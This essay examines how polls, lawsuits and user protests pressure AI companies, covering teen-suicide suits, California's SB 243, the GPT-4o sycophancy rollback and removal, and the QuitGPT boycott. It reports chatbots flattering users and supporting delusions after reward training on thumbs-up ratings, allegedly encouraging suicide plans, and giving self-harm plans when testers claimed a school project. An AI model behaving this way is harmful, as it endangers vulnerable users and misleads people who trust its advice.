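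In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last on a list of 13 issues voters cared about, according to *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The poll was conducted for a group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate who campaigned for AI safety rules, and the group had no reason to want AI to rank last. In Gallup's October survey, the leading issues were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026).

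Even so, AI did become a higher priority for the public after the summer. In Navigator Research's polls, the share of people who put it among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, then to 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue that Navigator tested grew as much during the year. Support for regulation rose only six points from December to October, so the main change was that people who already wanted rules began to care more about getting them.

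The break-ins are a plausible cause, but Amodei and other industry leaders were also calling for slower development that autumn, and candidates were arguing about AI in the midterm campaign. Navigator's monthly figures can't separate these influences or show whether the increase will last. In other fields, attention has often faded within months of an accident.

Part of the concern about AI is about data centres, which can raise electricity bills and take up local land. Gallup found that 30% of registered voters considered data centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress. A politician can respond to those voters by blocking a data centre, but that doesn't make AI models safer.

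### Does policy follow opinion?

For decades, political scientists have studied whether governments follow public opinion, mostly in the United States. Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, collected polls from 1935 to 1979 that repeated the same question. They found 357 significant shifts in opinion on policies, then checked how each policy had changed by a year later. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion in 153 cases, in the opposite direction in 78 and not at all in 120. The other six were unclear.

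When policy changed, it moved in the same direction as public opinion 66% of the time (153 out of 231), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Including cases where policy didn't change, it moved with opinion only 43% of the time. Policy matched opinion more often on salient issues and after large shifts in opinion, about nine times in ten when opinion had moved by 20 points or more. Opinion on AI has been lopsided but fairly steady, and the issue's salience has been low, so Page and Shapiro's results give less reason to expect action than a headline figure of 77% might suggest.

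*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) examined whose opinions influence policy. It took 1,779 proposed policy changes from polls between 1981 and 2002 and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. It estimated the views of people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income scale, and scored the positions of 43 powerful interest groups.

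They then used regression, a statistical method that estimates the contribution of each factor while holding the others constant. An estimate of 1 would mean that going from the lowest to the highest support takes a proposal from certain failure to certain adoption. The estimates were 0.76 for the affluent, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for the average citizen, the last of which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

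The data are weaker than newspapers suggested when they reported this as proof that America was an oligarchy. The views of middle-income and affluent Americans were highly correlated, at 0.78, which makes it hard to tell whose views mattered. All three factors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) re-examined the same 1,779 proposals in *When Do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 of them. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time. With so few cases, the margin of error is about seven points, so this could easily be an even split.

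Enns (2015), in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued that policy ended up roughly where it would have if politicians had listened only to the middle class. Gilens replied that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no real influence, and could lose out whenever the two groups disagree. Both points can be true, because policy can match what the middle class wants without the middle class having influenced it.

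Two other findings from Gilens and Page are less disputed and matter more for AI. The American system favours leaving things as they are, so even when about 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only 43% of the time. Business groups also had nearly twice the estimated influence of groups with mass memberships. Public support of 86% for independent safety standards therefore does not guarantee that Congress will require them, particularly if AI companies oppose the details.

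### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), he separated how much of a policy people want from how much more they want than they already have:

demand for more = preferred level − actual level

Suppose people want AI regulation at a level of 7 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the current level is 2. Their demand for more regulation is 5. If a new law raises the level to 5, that demand falls to 2, even though people still want a level of 7.

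Wlezien tested the idea on American spending from the 1970s to the early 1990s. He compared what Congress provided for defence and five areas of social policy with regular polls that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on each. When spending went up, support for further increases went down. The pattern was clear for defence and for the social programmes taken together.

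Annenberg's question about whether the government has done "too little" to regulate AI measures the same kind of gap. If Congress passes an AI law and the figure falls from 68% to 50%, the drop would not show that voters like AI companies more. A weak law could also reduce the pressure for a strong one, because few people will read it closely enough to see that it is weak. Spending is easier to follow than safety testing, so the public may adjust its demands less accurately to changes in AI policy than it did to changes in defence spending.

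### Why a match does not prove influence

If policy moves the same way as an earlier change in opinion, the public may have caused it, but there are other explanations. Politicians can lead opinion, as may have happened when Democrats became more worried about AI while their candidates were attacking Trump over it in a campaign. An accident or a break-in can also alarm voters and officials at the same time. Officials might then tighten the rules because of a technical report they had read, and might have done so even if no voter had heard of the incident, but the polls would still appear to predict their decision.

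Pollsters also tend to ask about subjects that are already in the news. Studies that rely on old polls therefore include few of the obscure decisions that officials and lobbyists settle between themselves, so they probably make governments look more responsive than they are. Page and Shapiro checked whether opinion or policy changed first and concluded that opinion influenced policy more than the reverse, but even when one changed before the other, something else could have caused both changes.

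An experiment in New Mexico tested whether legislators vote differently when they learn what their constituents want. In 2008 the state's legislature met to consider the governor's plans for spending a budget surplus, which included a tax rebate. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, polled more than 10,000 residents and sent the results for their own districts to a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the lower house. Those members were much more likely than the rest to vote the way their constituents wanted. Because the recipients were chosen at random, the difference must have come from either the information or chance, which is harder to rule out in such a small group. But this was a simple question about money, and lobbyists had much less at stake than they do in AI regulation.

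No published experiment appears to test whether legislators change their position on AI policy when they learn what their constituents think. In the closest experiment, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others gave expert information, and legislators engaged about equally with both, for example by clicking on links. But the emails came from an organisation rather than constituents, and clicking a link doesn't show how a legislator would vote.

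In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff surveyed put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, while 93% included the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). They were broadly right about voters at the time, but staff who still believed this in October would have missed most of the rise that Navigator measured.

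Letters from constituents could correct such beliefs, but AI is making those letters a less reliable guide to public opinion. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, sent about 32,000 emails on subjects such as gun control and abortion to some 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote the rest. Legislators replied to the GPT-3 emails almost as often as to the students' emails, with a difference of less than two percentage points. A company or campaign group could therefore fake a wave of public concern about an AI bill, and legislators who had learned to distrust such emails might ignore genuine concern.

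## Teenage suicides and changes to chatbots

Legislators can dismiss a letter or a poll more easily than testimony from a parent whose child has died. Bereaved families began suing the makers of two popular chatbots in 2024, and both companies have since restricted what teenagers can do with their products.

### The first two lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. On 22 October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

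Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had isolated him from his family and encouraged his plans. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first lawsuit of its kind against OpenAI. The company denies causing his death. In a court filing that November, it argued that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

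Suicide usually has several causes. Chat records can prove what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened if the teenager had never used it.

### How quickly companies and officials responded

| Public event | Response | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up with a suicide helpline and new limits for minors, 22 October | 0 |
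| Garcia's lawsuit | A California senator introduces SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, 30 January 2025 | 100 |
| Two Texas families sue Character.AI, 9 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers, 12 December | 3 |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI describes its planned safeguards, 26 August | 0 |
| The Raines' lawsuit | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month, 2 September | 7 |
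| The Raines' lawsuit | The Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies, 11 September | 16 |
| The Raines' lawsuit | A Senate subcommittee hears Garcia and Matthew Raine, 16 September | 21 |
| The Raines' lawsuit | OpenAI launches parental controls, 29 September | 34 |
| The Raines' lawsuit | California's governor signs SB 243, 13 October | 48 |
| The Senate hearing | OpenAI announces age estimation, 16 September | 0 |
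| The Senate hearing | OpenAI launches age estimation, 20 January 2026 | 126 |
| Senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors, 28 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for minors, 29 October | 1 |
| Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, 6 November 2025 | OpenAI launches an alert system for adults, 7 May 2026 | 182 |

Both companies made announcements on the day they were sued, but the larger changes took weeks or months. The Peak reported that OpenAI made its first announcement within hours of the news.

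Character.AI announced its ban on minors one day after the senators' proposal, so it must have started planning the ban earlier. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection regulator, had another reason to open its inquiry besides the Raines' lawsuit. Four weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules let its chatbots have romantic conversations with children. The commission used its existing powers to ask the companies how they tested their chatbots and measured the effects on children, but such an inquiry does not require a company to change anything.

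### Parental controls and age estimation

To use ChatGPT's parental controls, a parent must link accounts with the teenager, who has to accept. The teenager's account then filters more graphic content and viral challenges. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off voice mode, image creation and the memory of past conversations. OpenAI developed the controls with Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025).

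Parents cannot read the conversations. When OpenAI's software detects a possible crisis, a small team reviews it and alerts the parents if it finds signs of acute distress, according to Newswav's *OpenAI releases parental controls for ChatGPT* (2025). A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parents are then notified, according to Thurrott.

These controls don't help teenagers whose parents never set them up, a gap that age estimation is meant to fill. OpenAI's software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the account's age and the times of day the user is active. It applies the teenage restrictions to anyone it classifies as a minor, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

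Character.AI went further, first limiting minors to two hours of open-ended chat a day and then ending such chats for them by 25 November 2025, though they could still make videos and stories. It also estimates users' ages. Its chief executive had said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban probably cost the company much less than it would have cost a service that depended on teenagers.

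### Handling a crisis conversation

On the day of the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail in long conversations. According to the company's statement, quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support*, the chatbot might recommend a helpline when someone first mentioned suicide but give an unsafe answer after many more messages. A teenager who confided in ChatGPT for months could therefore have less protection than someone who asked it one alarming question.

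OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. It also retrained its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, and reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that this cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. According to The Decoder, the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations about suicide rose from 77% to 91%. These rates don't apply to ordinary chats, which are easier to handle.

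Even a low failure rate matters at ChatGPT's size. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent (ConsumerAffairs, *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, 2025). With 700 million users, that would be about a million people a week.

Most of those people are adults, as are most of the plaintiffs. Of eight early cases against OpenAI, five concerned deaths, at the ages of 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Parental controls could have helped at most the two who were under 18. OpenAI later added an optional feature for adults, described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), that lets a user name a friend or relative whom the company may alert in a crisis. It can help only people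 who set it up beforehand.

A more recent update tries to fix the weakness in long conversations by giving the model short summaries of worrying signs from earlier in a user's conversations. OpenAI reports that this improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then its default model, but again only the company's own tests support the figure.

### Independent tests

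Campaign groups and journalists have run most of the outside tests. In one test before the changes, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT usually began with a warning but gave detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury once the researchers said the request was for a school project.

The same group later sent 120 prompts on such subjects to both GPT-4o and its successor, GPT-5. The researchers judged 52 of GPT-4o's answers harmful (43%) and 63 of GPT-5's (53%). With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance, but the results are no evidence that the newer model was safer. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the version for software developers, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had not tested the company's October improvements.

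Two other groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested Character.AI in 2025, after it introduced its separate model for teenagers. Adults using accounts registered to children spent 50 hours talking to its characters and recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The testers were looking for such interactions, so an ordinary teenager would probably have had fewer. Still, the result suggests that Character.AI's first round of changes was not enough. The company ended open-ended chats for minors less than three months later.

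Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the *Washington Post*, got around ChatGPT's parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. Age estimation might eventually flag such an account, but the software has little data on a new one.

In November 2025, Common Sense Media and a Stanford psychiatry laboratory published tests that used teenage accounts on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots mostly responded well to a single, explicit message about suicide, but missed warning signs that were spread over longer conversations. Common Sense Media had helped to design OpenAI's controls, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their failings.

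None of these tests measured whether fewer teenagers came to harm. To find out, a company could introduce a feature at different times in similar places and let outside researchers compare the results.

One recent death suggests that the safeguards still have gaps. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, almost seven months after OpenAI launched parental controls. His father alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversations or alert anyone when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. He told Focal News that the family had never worried about Mathias's use of ChatGPT (*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Parents who see no danger are unlikely to set up controls. A single case cannot show how often the safeguards work, because deaths they prevent do not lead to lawsuits.

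### How a lawsuit creates pressure before a verdict

A complaint is usually public from the day a family files it, and it can include chat records. The Raines alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, but that nobody had intervened. Reporters could publish that figure immediately, and OpenAI had to respond to it before any trial.

If a judge lets the case continue, each side must give the other relevant documents, a process called discovery. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the family's lawyers said they would prove OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for profit. They allege that the company compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch it before a Google announcement. Internal emails could confirm or refute this, and would be much better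 evidence of a race between companies than game-theory models. But judges often let companies keep such documents confidential until a trial.

Discovery can also hurt the families. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI's lawyers had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service. Other parents may decide not to sue if they expect the same treatment.

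Damages add some pressure, though probably less than the publicity. If 33 plaintiffs each had a 20% chance of winning $10 million, the expected cost would be $66 million, which OpenAI could easily afford. A ruling that ChatGPT was defective would be more serious, because others among its hundreds of millions of users could use the ruling in their own lawsuits.

A lawsuit also gives legislators a named family and a specific failure to correct. Garcia campaigned for SB 243 with its author, Senator Steve Padilla. When she and Matthew Raine testified in the Senate, they could describe particular conversations that a new rule might have stopped.

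### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it is AI. The company must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people at risk to crisis services. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

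People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

The law required some safeguards that companies could otherwise have dropped, and it applied to rivals that no family had sued. But it requires less than Character.AI had agreed to do by then. Legislators removed a requirement for regular outside audits, and some child-safety groups withdrew their support. The duties towards minors also apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives it little reason to find out. On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred minors from many companion chatbots, saying that it might amount to a total ban.

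SB 243 became law 356 days after Garcia sued. The thalidomide scandal led to a law much faster, but Kefauver's bill was already in Congress when the scandal broke, whereas Padilla introduced SB 243 only after Garcia's lawsuit.

### Settlements and rulings up to December 2026

Garcia won the first important ruling in May 2025. At that stage of the case, the judge rejected Character.AI's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected its chatbot's output, and she let the claims against Google continue, as ABC7 News reported in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot* (2025). She also allowed claims that the app's design made it a defective product.

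In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms. The settlement spared Garcia a trial due that November, but it meant that no jury would decide whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death, and that the public would not see the evidence the trial might have produced.

The same month, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 cases against OpenAI to be coordinated, despite one plaintiffs' lawyer's objections, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases in the group, Focal News reported. Coordination lets the families share evidence, which makes each new case cheaper to bring.

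The families' lawsuits depend largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, whereas families suing over a service would generally have to prove negligence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and courts have reached different conclusions about similar software, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains. The families point to design choices in GPT-4o, which an April 2025 update briefly made overly flattering. They must also prove that the chatbot's replies were a cause of the death, which is difficult when the person was already in distress.

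States have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more followed on 14 October, 414 days after the Raines sued. They accuse the company of making false claims about safety and of collecting children's data without proper consent, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state can sue without a bereaved family coming forward, and it can seek penalties on behalf of the public. The complaints also cite OpenAI's agent break-ins, over which California brought its own case in November.

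Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties, though Harrison Dupré notes that it had also struggled to earn revenue. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits and leaves the people suing to compete with other creditors for the company's remaining assets. Garcia's decision to sue Google as well looks shrewd, because Google could pay compensation whatever happened to Character.AI.

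### Were the changes already planned?

There is some evidence that OpenAI was already working on these problems. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, 22 days before the Raines sued, announced break reminders and said that OpenAI was working on detecting distress. On 2 September, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described the company's latest work as "already underway". OpenAI could hardly have built and tested parental controls from nothing in the 34 days between the lawsuit and their release.

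But the lawsuit probably affected the timing. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI said it had planned to share more after its next major update but felt it was important to do so immediately because of "recent heartbreaking cases". It announced age estimation a few hours before the Senate hearing. Earlier pressure may also have prompted the plans, since Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before the Raines sued OpenAI.

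OpenAI had commercial reasons both to act and to wait. Parents and schools are more likely to accept a product they consider safe. But The Decoder reports that a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT, and a company that sees them that way gains from users' emotional attachment.

Character.AI said that news reports and questions from regulators had contributed to its decision to impose the ban, which it did not present as a long-standing plan. Pressure is therefore a more convincing explanation for the ban than for OpenAI's work on distress. At OpenAI, pressure most likely brought forward changes that would have come later, perhaps in a weaker form.

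If it took lawsuits to make both companies act faster to protect their own users, people harmed by a chatbot they had never used would probably find it harder to get a similar response.

### Objections to the new restrictions

To detect a crisis, software and sometimes staff must examine very private conversations. In a proposed class action against OpenAI, users allege that outside companies reviewed millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (2026). The case does not concern the teenage safeguards, but someone who has read about it may hesitate to tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Alerting parents could also endanger a teenager if the parents are violent or are causing the distress.

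Age estimation has drawbacks for adults. Suppose a service has 100 million adult users and 10 million teenagers. If its software mistakes 5% of the adults for minors and misses 10% of the teenagers, it restricts five million adults and leaves one million teenagers unprotected. Stricter software would catch more teenagers but restrict more adults, who would then have to hand over a photograph or an identity document. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this loss of privacy when he announced the system and called it a worthwhile trade-off. A month later he announced that OpenAI would relax its restrictions for adults, because its caution over mental health had made ChatGPT less useful to people without such problems.

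Restricting chatbots may take help away from some vulnerable people. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 credited it with stopping them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, so it is weak evidence that the chatbot prevented deaths. But a lonely teenager may feel the loss of a companion that disappears overnight, whether or not it was good for them. Partly for this reason, Character.AI reduced minors' hours over several weeks. This was gentler than a sudden ban, but the company had less than a month to prepare them.

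## Users' protests over ChatGPT

ChatGPT users who dislike something OpenAI has done can complain or cancel without waiting for a court or a new law. They did so in large numbers three times between April 2025 and March 2026, first over an update that made ChatGPT more flattering, then over the removal of an older model, and then over a contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI made some concessions each time.

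### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. Users soon posted examples of ChatGPT praising almost any idea they put to it, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the chatbot had supported delusions and destructive plans. AI experts and former executives also complained.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and on Monday started restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Lost subscriptions are very unlikely to have prompted the reversal, because the company acted so quickly.

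OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the probable cause of the flattery. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, a scoring system rates the answer, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited flattery.

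Users had therefore helped to cause the behaviour they complained about. A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, but not whether the advice later turned out well. The small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for flattery, and it released the update because the users' reactions were good. It later said this was "the wrong call".

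OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release even when its metrics looked good. This is a more substantial change than withdrawing one update, but it is harder for customers to verify. The company was already monitoring how people used the new version, so it might have withdrawn the update without a public outcry, though perhaps not within four days.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

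On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and took GPT-4o away from most ChatGPT users. OpenAI gave no notice, as the programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, asking for the old model back. The next day OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to restore it for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, but free users did not get it back. By 12 August every paying user had it again, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to Willison (2025).

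TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reported that several people said online that they had cancelled their subscriptions. These individual announcements don't show how many people left.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from the protest's first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it for work, with some posts doing both. Many users also resented having no choice, and one compared OpenAI to a parent snatching away a child's plate. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of what most ChatGPT users wanted.

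A later study, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), classified about 57,000 posts. Roughly 15% were about people's experiences with GPT-4o, and a slightly larger share was about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Another 10% were about users' rights and AI governance. People seem to have been about as angry at how OpenAI removed the model as at losing it.

Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving) and "voice" (staying to complain). Leaving made little sense for people who wanted GPT-4o in particular, because no rival sold it.

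OpenAI's concession lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI had promised "plenty of notice", but this was only fifteen days. The percentage also understates the model's popularity, because only paying users could choose it. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers that February. If the 0.1% applied to all weekly users, it would be 900,000 people, or nearly 2% of subscribers.

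OpenAI (2026) said the protest shaped the personality of two later models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and led to new settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that some users had already begun building their own replacements for GPT-4o.

Software developers kept access to GPT-4o for longer. OpenAI will shut down the last general versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, although it now lists six months as its usual minimum for generally available models. Supporters were still campaigning in October 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes one who asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it.

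### Opposite demands on safety

Users complained in April that GPT-4o flattered people, but in August users defended it against a replacement that many of them found cold. The two groups may have had few members in common, and nobody was asking for the update that OpenAI had withdrawn in favor of an earlier version. But the earlier version had critics too. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before April, and the families now suing over suicides blame the model's design.

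VentureBeat reported one critic's argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. The argument is more persuasive about people who had come to depend on the model emotionally, because their loyalty is a poor guide to whether it was good for them. It doesn't apply to everyone in the campaign. For example, a designer who has spent a year learning to get good work out of one model has a practical reason to want it back.

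Altman admitted that users' attachment made him uneasy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported that he promised to make GPT-5 warmer, but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o". A company that follows its customers' preferences will make its model as warm as they like, which may be warmer than is safe for a lonely or delusional user. It isn't clear that offering only GPT-5 would have been safer, though, because the Center for Countering Digital Hate's small test found no improvement over GPT-4o on self-harm and similar subjects.

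### The Pentagon dispute and the boycott

The QuitGPT campaign began in January 2026, before OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement. Its organisers objected to political donations by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and to the US immigration agency's use of an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reports the organisers' claim that more than 17,000 people had pledged to cancel.

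On Friday 27 February Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to those Anthropic wanted.

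If the limits were similar, OpenAI had kept the principle that Anthropic was defending. But it had taken business from a rival that the government was punishing for holding out, and the speed of the deal made that obvious. A federal judge later blocked the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to a headline in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Sees Record Subscriber Growth*.

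QuitGPT now urged people to leave ChatGPT over the deal. Within days Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports that he said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, and that he called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a very bad decision. He did not offer to give up the contract. A ban on domestic surveillance could be a real restriction, but customers cannot see how the military uses AI on classified systems.

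### How many people left ChatGPT

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the best figures on the first few days, which come from the data firm Sensor Tower and cover the United States.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| People deleting the ChatGPT app, 28 February | Up 295% on the day before |
| ChatGPT downloads, 28 February | Down 13% on the day before |
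| ChatGPT downloads, 1 March | Down a further 5% |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT, 28 February | Up 775% on the day before |
| Daily users of the ChatGPT app, 1 March | Down 2% on the previous week |
| Visits to ChatGPT's website, 1 March | Down 17% on the previous week |
| Claude downloads, 28 February | Up 51% on the day before |

Many headlines used the 295% figure, which is the rise in deletions, not the share of users who deleted the app. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, a 295% rise means about four in 1,000 did. The small drop in daily users is a better measure of the damage. The fall in website visits looks worse, but Lee compares a Sunday with Monday, 23 February, and some of the fall may be because people work less on Sundays.

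Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart on 28 February, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

QuitGPT's own numbers are much bigger and vaguer. The campaign claimed 1.5 million participants by 2 March, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026). It later claimed 2.5 million, which included people who had cancelled, people who had pledged to stop using ChatGPT and people who had only shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. On its website, quoted by TechRounder, the campaign calls the larger total an estimate based on signatures, social media shares and app data.

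Even if all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost 5% of its subscribers but only 2.4% of its revenue, or $600 million a year out of an annualized $25 billion. The actual loss was probably far smaller.

Cancellations over the boycott are also hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. YipitData, which analyses emailed receipts, followed 40,857 people who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025. About 20% had stopped paying for ChatGPT by the end of June. Among 2,439 people who had paid for both, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5% kept only ChatGPT. This is good evidence that Claude was winning customers from ChatGPT, but people may have switched because they thought Claude worked better. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that switching between AI services jumps when a company releases a major new model.

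Claude's growth had other causes too. Its sharpest rise in new subscribers ran from late January through February, starting well before OpenAI's deal. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* credits new products and marketing as well as the Pentagon dispute. Claude's paying customers grew about 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). But OpenAI still had around five times as many paid accounts as Anthropic in March, according to card data in Frommer's *Claude is getting consumers to spend real money on AI* (2026).

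*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that QuitGPT was still active in June, when OpenAI was considering a share sale. The possible sale could give the campaign new influence, because a company about to sell shares has more to lose from bad publicity.

### When boycotts win concessions

A boycott can work without hurting sales much. In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), Brayden King examined boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to give in when a boycott attracted more press coverage and when their reputation or sales had already been falling.

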